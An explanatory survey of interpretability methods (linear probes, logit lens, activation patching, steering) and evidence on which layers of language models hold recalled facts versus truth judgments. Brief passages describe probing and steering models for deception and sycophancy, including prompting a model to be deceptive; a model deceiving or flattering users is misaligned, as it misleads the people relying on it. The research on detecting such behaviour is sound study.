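# Where language models represent facts and judgments across their layers

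## How researchers measure where a model represents something

A large language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes those lists through a stack of processing blocks called layers. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that is widely used in this field, has 32 layers and keeps 4,096 numbers for each token. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such models work internally, record these numbers and try to work out what information they hold at each layer. One idea from this work is that recalled facts, such as which country a city is in, are easiest to read at one depth, while judgments, such as whether a statement is true or a request harmful, are easiest to read at another. Whether this is true depends a good deal on what "easiest to read"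 means, which research groups don't all define the same way.

### Layers and the residual stream

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the picture that much later work uses. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, begins by looking up a starting vector for each token, its embedding. Every layer then reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. The running total is the residual stream, and because layers only ever add to it, one can write it as a plain sum:

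residual stream after layer ℓ = embedding + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer ℓ

Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so in "The city of Paris is in", the vector at "in" can carry information from "Paris". A feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into scores for every token in the vocabulary, which determine the model's prediction.

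Information that one layer adds to the stream stays there until a later layer cancels it, so the layer where a researcher can read a fact may not be the layer that computed it. For example, if a researcher can read the country of Paris at layer 20, layer 9 may have computed it and the layers in between may have passed it along.

### Training a probe at every layer

The standard tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts one property from the activations (the recorded numbers) of one layer. Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed it for image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, because probes measure the network without changing it.

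Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, give a typical recipe. They took 1,594 statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France", half of them false, and ran each one through the model. At every layer they saved the residual stream at the last token. They then trained a separate probe for each layer on 1,116 of the statements and scored it on the other 478. The probe is a logistic regression:

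p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the saved vector, μ is the average vector over the training statements, and w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The dot product reduces 4,096 numbers to one score, z, and σ converts that score into a probability. Scores of −2, 0 and 2 give probabilities of 0.12, 0.5 and 0.88. Training adjusts w until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. The resulting w is a direction in the space of activations, the truth direction at that layer, and 32 layers give 32 different directions. A simpler method, which needs less compute, skips the training and subtracts the average vector of the false statements from that of the true ones.

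Most of these studies evaluate probes with AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose two true statements score 2.1 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.9 and −1.0. The probe ranks three of the four true–false pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value near 0 means the probe ranks nearly every pair in the wrong order. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) prefer AUROC to accuracy because it needs no cut-off score, and no single cut-off suits both kinds of probe.

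A high AUROC at one layer doesn't show that the layer added the information the probe reads. Alain and Bengio pointed out that layers cannot add information about the input. The words "Paris is in Germany" already determine whether the statement is true, and the layers convert that information into a form that a linear classifier can use. In their image classifiers, the probes improved at almost every layer towards the output, but those networks had been trained on the same labels that the probes predicted. A language model is trained mainly to predict tokens, so truth or harm need not be easiest to read at the last layer.

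In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) stresses that researchers train the probe separately from the model, so its success shows a correlation but does not establish that the model uses the information. Belinkov also describes checking the probe by training it again on randomly assigned labels. If it still does well, it has memorised its examples, and its score on the real labels is weaker evidence that the model represents the property.

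### Reading without a probe, and testing for causes

The logit lens needs no labelled examples. It applies the model's own final matrix to the residual stream at a middle layer to get the token the model would predict next if it stopped there. A variant, the tuned lens, first applies a small learned correction for each layer. Henry (2026) observes in *The Concept Allocation Zone* that the lens suits things that have a word of their own. It is therefore better suited to "France", which is a token, than to credibility or moral worth, which do not map neatly onto one.

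A study that located facts with the logit lens and judgments with probes could find a gap in depth that came from the difference in methods. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) tracked emotions in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a 28-layer model that takes text, sound and images. Their probe had reached 95% of its best accuracy by layer 20. Under the logit lens, the word for the emotion ranked thousands of places down until layer 22, then rose to the top at layer 23.

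Activation patching tests whether the activations at a particular layer and token affect the model's output. A researcher runs the model on "The city of Paris is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The city of Rome is in" and replaces the activations at one layer and one token with the saved ones. If the second run then continues with "France" instead of "Italy", the copied activations carried the information that determined the country. Repeating this at each layer shows where that information affects the output.

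Steering also intervenes, but it adds a chosen direction instead of copying from another run. Wang and colleagues used the rule

h ← h + α · ‖h‖ · v

where v is a direction of length one, ‖h‖ is the length of the current vector and α sets the strength. With α at 0.12, the push is 12% as long as the vector it changes. They paired each push with one of equal size in a random direction, a control that any such experiment needs, since a large enough shove anywhere will change what a model writes.

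### Four things that "peak" can mean

Onset is the first layer at which a probe passes a threshold that researchers choose. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, required an AUROC of at least 0.65 at two neighbouring depths, 5% of the network apart. For one 7-billion-parameter model on one set of questions, the onset came at 15% depth with an AUROC of 0.67, while the best layer reached 0.84. The measured onset also depends on how closely the sampled depths are spaced. When they originally sampled only five depths, every onset fell at 25%, 50% or 75%. More than half moved to 5% when they sampled 21 depths.

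"Peak" usually means the layer where a property is most readable, but a property may have more than one. Henry measured the distance between the averages of two classes, relative to the spread within each, for seven concepts in 35 models, and found about two separate regions per concept and model. In Pythia-1.4B, a small research model, the order of events in time had one peak at 17% depth and another at 50%, so reporting only the higher peak would leave out the other.

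A probe may also transfer best to new tasks at a layer well past the one where it first becomes accurate. In the tests by Poulis and colleagues, a probe on simple statements about cities was nearly perfect from layer 4 of 32, but up to layer 10 it ranked false negated versions of those statements above true ones. For detecting truth in general, the relevant depth is where the probe starts to transfer.

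Last, researchers can look for the layer where changing the property most affects behaviour, which often differs from the layers described above. The table compares the layer where the property is most readable with the most effective place to steer. The Llama rows come from Bajwa and Poesio, who steered blocks of five layers, and the Qwen, Phi and MiniCPM rows come from Wang and colleagues. The rows for Whisper and HuBERT, two speech models, come from *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026).

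| Model | Property | Most readable layer | Most effective layer for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | deception | 12 | 11–15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | high stakes | 20 | 6–10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | emotion | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | emotion | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | emotion | 10 | 19 |
| Whisper | speaker's sex or gender | 9 | 23 |
| HuBERT | speaker's age | 13 | 12 |

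Steering works best before the most readable layer in some rows, after it in others, and at about the same layer for deception and for speaker's age. Some entries are also uncertain. Pushing MiniCPM towards joy at four layers at once had no detectable effect, so its "best" steering layer may be barely better than the others. In Qwen, changing α from 0.08 to 0.12 moved the best layer from 18 to 20.

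The result also depends on which behaviour is measured. Bajwa and Poesio chose which blocks to steer by how far steering shifted the model's yes-or-no verdict on a transcript. When they let the model write freely, the same kind of steering changed the text little on most of their test sets. A layer can also look causally unimportant because later layers undo the change. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the effect of steering at a single layer, picked for its probe accuracy, faded within a few layers, while the effect of steering across a range of layers lasted to the output.

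### Counting layers

To compare models of different sizes, researchers convert layer numbers into relative depth, from 0% at the input to 100% at the output. The percentage depends on how they count the layers. If numbering starts at one, layer 16 of 32 is at 50%. If it starts at zero, as it does in most software, "layer 16" is the seventeenth block, and its depth is 17/32, or 53%. Wang and colleagues number from zero and divide by the highest number, which gives 16/31, or 52%. Henry also numbers from zero but divides by the total count, so the thirteenth block of 24 appears as 50%. Some studies count the embedding as an extra state at the bottom. For example, Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, counts 29 states for a model with 28 blocks.

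These discrepancies amount to about one layer. That can produce a gap of three percentage points between two properties, but not a gap of 30.

### How sharp is a peak?

Take an invented case. In a 32-layer model, a probe for some judgment scores an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 14, 0.93 at layer 18 and 0.925 at layer 22, each with a standard error of 0.02. The peak is at layer 18, or 56% depth, and a paper could truthfully report that. But the lead over layer 14 is half the error on either number. If the errors are independent, the error on the difference is √(0.02² + 0.02²), about 0.028, and a fresh set of test statements would put layer 14 ahead more than one time in three even if the measured values were exactly right. The data support "readable from layer 14 to layer 22", a stretch covering a quarter of the network. They do not support "peaks at 56%". (Real errors at different layers are correlated,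 because the probes see the same statements. The proper test resamples the statements and recomputes the difference each time.)

Experiments with real probes show the same uncertainty about which layer is best. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, picked the best layer for detecting unsafe requests eight times, using training sets that overlapped heavily. The best layer ranged from 12 to 23 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 27 to 45 in Qwen2.5-14B. For one of Kazei's properties, nearly every layer in the network scored within one standard deviation of the best.

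The same problem affects the Llama rows in the table. Deception becomes readable early in that model and remains so, with an AUROC of 0.996 or above from layer 11 to layer 20. The table lists layer 12 as the best layer for deception because Bajwa and Poesio took the earliest layer with the top score. The eight-layer gap between layer 12 and the best layer for high stakes, layer 20, therefore doesn't show that the two are most readable at different depths.

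Picking the best of many layers also inflates the score. If 32 layers held no information and each measurement had an independent error of 0.02, the highest score would still average around 0.54. The real inflation is smaller because neighbouring layers are similar, but it is still why Kazei warns against reading much into margins of a couple of percentage points. One remedy is to choose the layer using only training data, as Tsatsos did. Another is to fix the depth beforehand. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares models at two thirds of their depth, which removes the choice but can miss a model whose signal is strongest elsewhere.

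### The token, the prompt and the words themselves

A model has a residual stream at every token, so a measurement has to specify the token as well as the layer. Many studies read the last token of the prompt, because attention lets it draw on everything before it. This works badly when the evidence is elsewhere in the text. Bajwa and Poesio found that last-token probes did best on sycophancy, where the replies differed mainly in their final word, and worst on high-stakes conversations from outside the training data, where the evidence was spread across the text.

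The point in the text where researchers probe a model can matter more than the layer they probe. *Why2Speak* (2026) probed a model's upcoming decision at four points in its written reasoning. Up to three quarters of the way through, the probe's AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.68, no better than that of a classifier that used only the text. At the end it was 0.976, but by then a probe may be picking up what the model has just written.

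Researchers often avoid that problem with teacher forcing, which means feeding the model a prepared answer instead of letting it generate one. To study deception, Bajwa and Poesio gave the model the same unfinished true statement after an instruction to be honest and after one to be deceptive, and probed only the statement's tokens. Since the words were identical, any difference had to come from the context. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses prepared answers to compare candidates, scoring each by the average log probability that the model gives its tokens after a fixed question. A limitation of teacher forcing is that activations recorded while a model processes a prepared lie may differ from those recorded while it generates its own.

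The prompt also affects the measurement. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the truth direction was nearly perpendicular to the one they found without the question.

A probe can also score well by detecting particular words rather than the property being studied. If harmful requests mention bombs and harmless ones mention cakes, a word counter will separate them, and so will a probe at the lowest layers. Researchers can guard against this with a text-only baseline, a classifier that sees only the words of the prompt. In Kazei's experiments, Qwen3-1.7B refused 147 questions, all about events after its training data ended, and nearly every question about such events named a year. A probe for refusals could have scored well by detecting recent dates, so Kazei counts only the margin by which a probe beats the strongest of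 four baselines.

The margin over a text-only classifier is sometimes large. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.97 for sentiment with a method based on activations, against 0.83 for the text-only classifier, which cannot identify "not bad" as praise. But Ghosh and colleagues found no margin at onset for half of the model-and-task combinations they tested. An early onset reported without a baseline is therefore poor evidence that a model has computed anything early.

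### The claim under test

The claim is that factual content and evaluative judgments peak at different depths. Factual content is what the model recalls about the world, and an evaluative judgment is its assessment of something as true, correct, good, harmful or certain. A fair test would measure both in the same model, at comparable tokens and with the same definition of "peak". Both probes would need to beat a text-only baseline, and the gap between the peaks would need to be larger than the measurement error and any difference caused by how layers are counted.

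Facts and judgments are hard to separate because judging often requires recall. To judge whether "Paris is in France" is true, a model has to recall where Paris is. A difference in the layers where facts and judgments appear could therefore reflect the number of steps each task takes rather than a divide between the two. Poulis and colleagues report a similar difference within one kind of judgment, whether a statement is true. Truth became readable in earlier layers for simple factual statements than for arithmetic.

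## Where recalled facts appear

To complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra", a language model has to identify the country, find its capital and make it the top prediction. This work is spread over tokens as well as layers. The model processes the country at the subject token, "Australia", but predicts the next word from the residual stream at "is". Studies of the subject token have mostly concluded that models retrieve facts in the middle layers or earlier, but a 2026 study of the predicted word concluded that facts appear only at the very end of the network.

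### Causal tracing

The view that middle layers retrieve facts comes largely from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching, and applied it to GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they ran the model three times. In the first run they saved all the activations. In the second they added random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which usually destroyed the answer, "Seattle". In the third they kept the noise but restored one saved activation, at one token and one layer. The effect of that activation is

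indirect effect = P(Seattle | noise, one activation restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector at the last token of the subject at layer 15, about a third of the way up, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this recovery came from the feed-forward networks, whose outputs recovered up to 6.6 points there, compared with 1.6 for attention. Restoring activations at the final token of the prompt in the last layers also raised the probability, which is unsurprising because those activations are soon converted into the model's prediction.

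Meng and colleagues then froze the feed-forward networks' outputs for the subject token at their noisy values. Restoring a low layer now did little, while restoring a higher one still worked. The low-layer vector had mattered because of what the middle feed-forward networks computed from it. They proposed that these networks store facts: each takes in a vector that identifies a subject and adds properties of that subject, which attention later copies to the last token. As a further test, they rewrote the weights of a single middle layer to insert new facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris, and the edits worked.

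### From "Australia" to "is"

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, examined the copying step by stopping the last token from attending to chosen words, a few layers at a time. Blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words in earlier layers cut it by 35% to 45%. In the Australia prompt, "is" would therefore pick up "capital of" first and the country later. By then the subject's vector holds far more than the answer. When they decoded GPT-2's vector for "Iron Man" at layer 40, the top words included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark".

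In a newer model, this transfer ends abruptly. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, gave Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, a prompt asking for the capital of Russia. They then replaced the vector at "Russia" with the one from the same prompt about Japan. Replacing it at any layer up to 21 made the model answer "Tokyo". From layer 22 on, the model still answered "Moscow", because the information it needed had already moved to later tokens. That puts the transfer at about 62% of the model's depth. Gandikota, Loftus and colleagues, in *Evolution of LLM Stages*, which compares Llama models of several sizes, put it between 40% and 70%.

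### What later work has changed

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found no link between where causal tracing located a fact and where editing it worked best, using 652 facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model. Editing should work best at the traced layer if tracing finds where the model stores a fact. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well an edit worked, and adding the tracing result raised that only to 94.8%. Edits succeeded at almost every layer they tried, including layers where tracing found little, so a successful edit at a middle layer is poor evidence that the fact was stored there.

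The part of the layer that matters also varies by model family. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing on GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. Early feed-forward networks mattered most in GPT and Llama, but attention in the earliest layers mattered most in Qwen and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. Their tests partly conflicted, since cutting the attention path in the tracing set-up barely changed the result, while switching off attention entirely over five layers at a time did change it. Findings about the early site have been more consistent. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found it at the last subject token in all four models tested, including two that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right.

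Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) ran the most detailed recent test by intervention in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. For each model, they used 2,000 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They took the subject token's vector at one layer and used it unchanged at that token in every higher layer. They then looked for the earliest layer at which the model still answered correctly ("German" in this example). The average was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B (14% depth) and 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3-8B (22%), though some facts needed processing up to layer 15 or 20.

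Recalling most facts required several layers. In about 80% of cases, Hochman and colleagues also found a second, deeper set of layers that could produce the same answer when the researchers bypassed the usual ones. It is unknown whether models use these deeper layers in an ordinary run, but the results fit poorly with the idea that a single middle layer holds each fact.

### MechLens and "late crystallization"

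Gao (2026), in *MechLens*, asked when the answer becomes visible as a word. The main test used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and six base models, meaning models without instruction training. At every layer Gao applied the logit lens, ranked the whole vocabulary, and looked for the first token of the benchmark's correct answer:

emergence layer = lowest layer at which that token ranks in the top 10

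If the token never reached the top ten before the last layer, Gao recorded the last layer. This happened for 702 of the 817 questions (85.9%) in Qwen2.5-7B. Gao calls the pattern late crystallization and concludes that facts become explicit abruptly at the end of the network.

The 85.9% counts answers that stayed out of the top ten at layers 1 to 27, whether or not they entered it at layer 28. Gao labels this group "final / never". Many probably belong under "never", because Qwen2.5-7B scored the correct option highest on only 22% of the questions in the multiple-choice version. The first token also may not carry the fact, since many TruthfulQA answers are full sentences that can open with a word like "The" or "No". The figure is therefore an upper limit on the share of answers that first reach the top ten at the last layer, and it includes facts that the model may not know.

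Recording every "never" as the last layer also raises the average depth. The last column here uses Gao's published averages to exclude those cases.

| Model | Layers | Not in top 10 before the last layer | Mean emergence depth, all answers | Mean depth of answers that surfaced earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 85.9% | 97.5% | about 82% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 77.7% | 95.8% | about 81% |
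| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 71.0% | 91.9% | about 72% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 27.1% | 82.3% | about 76% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 93.4% | 96.2% | about 43% |
| Gemma-7B | 28 | 89.8% | 97.7% | about 79% |

In models other than Pythia, the answers that surfaced early entered the top ten at 72% to 82% depth, several layers before the end. In Pythia, only about 54 answers surfaced early.

Gao checked the result with a tuned lens and found that nearly the same share of answers, 85.7%, stayed hidden. Gao took this as evidence that the logit lens was not at fault. But the mean emergence layer fell from 27.3 to 25.1, which implies that the answers that surfaced early did so around layer 8 with the tuned lens, compared with layer 23 with the logit lens. The similar shares are little evidence about timing, because an answer that the model never predicts would stay hidden under both lenses. The share also depends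 on the cut-off, and is 64.7% for the top 100 and 100% for the top one. In the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, it drops to 37.3%.

Zahedi and colleagues tested only questions that the model gets right, using 80 single-fact questions that Gemma-3-4B answered correctly. They applied the logit lens to every token of each question, before the model had written anything. The correct answer ranked first at one or more tokens for 89% of the questions, typically from layer 25 of 34. A plausible wrong answer ranked first at most 5% of the time. The model, questions and tokens all differ from Gao's, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that much of the 85.9% reflects which answers Gao counted.

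Other evidence supports the weaker claim that answers become readable as words late in the network. In *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), the logit lens separated memorised answers from answers supplied in the prompt only in the second half of the network, in every model family tested. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports that models from GPT-2 to Llama-2 suppress correct predictions in the last layer.

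Gao also tried to make the models more truthful. One method, DoLa, favours tokens whose probability rises between an early layer and the last. *Steering off Course* (2025) explains that DoLa picks the early layer whose predictions differ most from the final ones. Another method, contrastive activation addition, steers the model by adding the average difference between its activations on truthful and untruthful prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, DoLa raised multiple-choice accuracy from 22.2% to 27.8%, and steering raised it to 25.6%. Steering did better in Llama-3.1-8B, where it raised accuracy from 19.0% to 25.3% and DoLa raised it to 19.3%, and in Mistral-7B, where steering reached 27.1% and DoLa 22.8%.

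Gao suggests choosing DoLa for models where more than about 80% of answers emerge late, and steering for the rest. That rule rests on three models. Only one is above that threshold, and the difference in that model was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). Scaling activations up or down gained at most two points. Multiplying the output of the final normalisation step by 1.2 raised Qwen's accuracy from 21.8% to 24.4%. None of these experiments shows where a fact is retrieved, since a method can make the right answer win wherever in the network it came from. Gao's causal tracing is more direct evidence, and it suggests early rather than late retrieval. In Pythia-1.4B, restoring the first layer's feed-forward network was more effective than restoring any other layer's for all eight prompts tried.

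### Retrieving a fact and producing its word

A model could retrieve a fact in early layers even if the logit lens shows the word only in late layers, provided the model first holds the fact in a form that the lens can't detect. The lens detects "Canberra" only when the information lies along the direction that the output stage uses for that word, and middle layers may use another direction. According to *PatchLens* (2026), information that a model relies on later may not appear as a top-ranked token at all.

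Zahedi and colleagues measured this with a second tool, the Jacobian lens. It estimates how a small change at a given layer changes the output, on average over many texts, so it can detect information that later layers will turn into a word. In Gemma-3-4B, the two lenses' directions for the same word had a cosine similarity of 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20 and 0.79 at layer 33 (0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical).

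Their clearest example is "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", where the model has to recall Texas before it can reach Austin. At the city's token, the Jacobian lens typically ranked the state among its top five words from layer 7, while the logit lens did so only from layer 22. To test whether the model used this information, they replaced only the Texas component of the vector at "Dallas" with a California component, at layer 21. The model answered "Sacramento". Such swaps produced the new state's capital in 92% of 40 cases, and random changes never did. The model had therefore retrieved the state and was relying on it at layer 21, where the logit lens typically could not yet detect it.

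The state became readable at the last token around layer 23, and the capital around layer 27. Swapping the state at that token almost never produced the new capital. In the Dallas prompt, the swap made the model output "California". A word can therefore be readable at a token without the model using it there to work out the answer.

When models answer in languages other than English, recalling the fact and wording the answer can be seen as separate steps. In *Paths Not Taken* (2025), the English answer ranked first around layer 21, and the word in the requested language overtook it only in the last layers. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) describes errors in which the model recalled the fact but failed to express it in the target language. The correct English answer ranked first in the middle-to-upper layers, but a wrong word in the target language then overtook it.

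The same can happen within one language. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, studied questions on which eight models chose the wrong first token. In 23% to 42% of these failures, the logit lens still ranked the right token above decoys of the same kind at some middle layer. Models also answered some questions correctly under one phrasing but not another. Copying the last token's vector at 75% depth from the successful phrasing to the failing one recovered the right first token in 56% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. Copying a vector from a different question recovered it in at most 12%. By that depth, then, the vector from the successful phrasing held information specific to the fact, usually enough for the remaining layers to produce the right first token.

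However, when Ruscio and Thompson pushed the final vector towards the right token, failures in which the correct answer was readable were no easier to repair than the others. The push usually fixed the first token, but only 31% to 38% of the full answers came out correct.

The depth at which a recalled fact appears depends on the event measured, and this affects any comparison with judgments. In Llama-3.1-8B, the subject needs no more processing at about 14% depth, but the answer enters the top ten at 72% or later. A truth probe that succeeds at 40% would therefore come after the fact by the first measure and before it by the second.

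### What would show that retrieval itself is late

Alternatively, attention might carry only the country's identity to "is", and the late layers might look up "Canberra" there. Geva and colleagues give this some support, since the attention heads that extract an answer often store links between subjects and their properties in their weights.

Several of the interventions above can't rule out that the model retrieves the fact at "is". Replacing the whole vector for Russia with the one for Japan changes both the country's identity and anything the model has recalled about it, so the expected answer is "Tokyo" whether retrieval happens at the country's token or at "is". Freezing the subject's vector at layer 5 shows that this token needs no further processing, but the model could still retrieve the fact at "is" in any layer.

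A better test changes the recalled property without changing the subject's identity. For example, one could replace only the Canberra component at "Australia" with a Wellington component. If the model then answered "Wellington", it must have retrieved the capital by that layer. The Texas swap is a test of this kind, and it is good evidence that one 4-billion-parameter model retrieves a city's state before the late layers. For single-step questions about capitals, Zahedi and colleagues swapped the country instead of the capital, so the equivalent evidence is missing.

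A failed swap would be weaker evidence than a successful one. When Zahedi and colleagues tried to swap words in antonym prompts, the swap almost never worked, but copying the whole vector worked 80% of the time. The vector contained the information, but the lens had no usable direction for it.

If the model retrieves the fact only in the late layers, no method should find "Canberra", as opposed to "Australia", at any token before those layers. Disabling the late layers at "is" should also remove the fact in every form, not just the word. A probe used to search for the fact would need to be tested on countries it wasn't trained on, because a probe trained on the pair "Australia, Canberra" could score well by recognising the country.

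Experiments that copy activations between phrasings have so far given mixed results on where recalled facts appear. Ruscio and Thompson recovered 50% to 90% of failing phrasings by copying only the late feed-forward outputs, and 39% to 74% by copying outputs from the middle of the network, so both regions can supply what the answer needs. The late layers could be retrieving the fact again or strengthening what earlier layers found. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) warns that the two are hard to tell apart when a model stores the same knowledge in several places.

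## Truth of statements and correctness of answers

If a model has to recall a fact before it can judge a statement, the statement's truth should become readable in a later layer than the fact itself. An experiment on negated sentences comes close to demonstrating this. It is harder to tell where models represent the correctness of answers, mainly because it is unclear what the probes for it detect.

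The truth of a statement a model reads is a different property from the correctness of an answer it writes. A model might reliably detect someone else's error about Paris but miss its own, because it tends not to write the errors it could detect. Many studies test a case between the two, using teacher forcing to have the model read a prepared answer instead of writing its own.

### Nine kinds of statement

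Poulis and colleagues used the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B to train probes on nine datasets, including one of simple statements about cities. The examples here are shortened.

| Task | Example | When truth becomes readable |
|---|---|---|
| F0: one fact | Paris is in France | near-perfect from layer 4 |
| F1: negation | Paris is not in Australia | early to middle layers |
| F2: two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | early to middle layers |
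| F3: two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille | early to middle layers |
| F4: counting | Exactly 2 of these five cities are in Germany | late |
| F5: double counting | Of these six cities, 2 are in Germany and 1 in Greece | late |
| A1: one operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | late |
| A2: two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | late |
| A3: three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 | late |

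At layer 12, the probe for single sums had an AUROC of only about 0.65, while the probes for F0 to F3 were already close to perfect. The false sums were off by between 1 and 10, so they were not obviously wrong. Probes for arithmetic truth kept improving through the late layers.

A model can solve F3, which looks like a counting task, just by checking whether both cities are in the country. Poulis and colleagues therefore lengthened the list one city at a time. The best probe's score was close to perfect with two cities, fell to about 0.8 with three, and changed little with four or five. Counting itself seems to be the obstacle, though longer lists also make longer sentences, and the experiment did not separate the two effects.

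The truth direction also accounted for much less of the variation in activations on the difficult tasks. At layer 25, it accounted for 17% on F0 and 29% on F2, but only about 1% on F4, F5 and single sums. A probe trained on F3 scored 0.57 on F4, while one trained on F4 reached 0.82. So the activations for F4 separate true from false, but along a different direction from the one that works for F3.

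Reporting a single "truth layer" for this model would therefore be misleading, even if every measurement used the same token and the same kind of probe.

### Why early probes get negation backwards

Between layers 4 and 10, the probe trained on simple statements almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones, with an AUROC near 0.

A probe that detected only whether the city and the country belong together would correctly score "Paris is in France" high and "Paris is in Australia" low. But it would also score the false statement "Paris is not in France" high and the true statement "Paris is not in Australia" low.

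Poulis and colleagues investigated this with two directions from earlier work by Lennart Bürger and colleagues. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a study of small models, defines them from the average activations of four kinds of sentence:

t_A = affirmative true − affirmative false

t_N = negated true − negated false

general truth direction ∝ t_A + t_N

polarity direction ∝ t_A − t_N

The general direction separates true from false whether or not the sentence contains "not". The polarity direction works for affirmative sentences and reverses for negated ones. Written out, it is

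(affirmative true + negated false) − (affirmative false + negated true)

The city is always in the named country in the first bracket and never in the second. Despite its name, the polarity direction marks whether the city and country match in these sentences, rather than whether the sentences contain "not".

At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 0.1. At layer 12, each explained about 0.33. By layer 16, the general direction explained more than the polarity direction, whose share was falling. In the later layers, the probes for simple factual tasks also pointed in similar directions from one layer to the next, unlike those in the early layers.

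Poulis and colleagues conclude that early probes may pick up surface features instead of truth. The algebra allows another reading, in which the model represents factual content before it judges truth. Whether Paris belongs with France can be read from layer 4, but the general direction for whether the sentence is true becomes dominant only after layer 12, at least eight layers later, or a quarter of the network. Both measurements come from the same model, token and kind of sentence, so comparing them is much fairer than comparing two studies. However, "Paris" and "France" often appear together in text, so an early probe could be detecting a familiar pair of words without the model having recalled a location.

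Research on negation fits this timing. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that in the early and middle layers, attention moves the information in "not" to the position of the word it negates, and that later layers play little role. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), probes at middle layers identified negated sentences with perfect accuracy in models including Llama-3.1-8B. By the middle of the network, then, the model has the information it needs to work out whether a negated sentence is true.

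The crossover at layer 12 also complicates earlier results. Bürger and colleagues analysed that layer alone and concluded that truth occupies a two-dimensional plane spanned by the general and polarity directions. Poulis and colleagues argue that the plane captures only one stage of a transition across layers. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, also chose layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B, because the gap between true and false statements was largest there relative to the spread within each group. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes did better than chance on four topics in Llama-3.1-8B, on none in Llama-2-7B and on all six in the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-70B.

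Bao and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' capability. But they probed only one layer of each model, so a model whose general truth direction forms at a slightly later layer would look the same as a model that never forms one. They did rule out the possibility that the probes were creating the truth direction out of the words alone. When they replaced Llama's trained weights with random ones, the probes' AUROC on one topic fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58.

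### Asking the model for a verdict

In the tests described so far, the model only reads a statement. Poulis and colleagues also put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, which changed the truth direction and made it transfer better between subjects. At layer 25, a probe trained on single sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest factual tasks without the question and 1.0 with it. A probe trained on two-step sums transferred weakly without the question and reached 0.96 with it. But the question made truth readable later for some tasks, most clearly F3, and transfer to the counting tasks stayed poor.

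Control prompts showed that the effect needed both a request for a verdict and a cue to deliver it. Keeping the question but dropping "Answer:" gave a truth direction much like the one for the bare statement. Replacing the question with a nonsense sentence but keeping "Answer:" shifted the direction less than the full prompt did, and did not improve transfer.

A plausible explanation is that the probe detects the verdict the model is preparing at "Answer:". Sums and cities call for the same kind of reply, so a direction learned on one would then work on the other. Prompts asking for "Yes" or "No" and prompts asking for "True" or "False" gave closely aligned directions, so the direction isn't tied to a particular word. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the model's subsequent answers, which would be the obvious test of this explanation.

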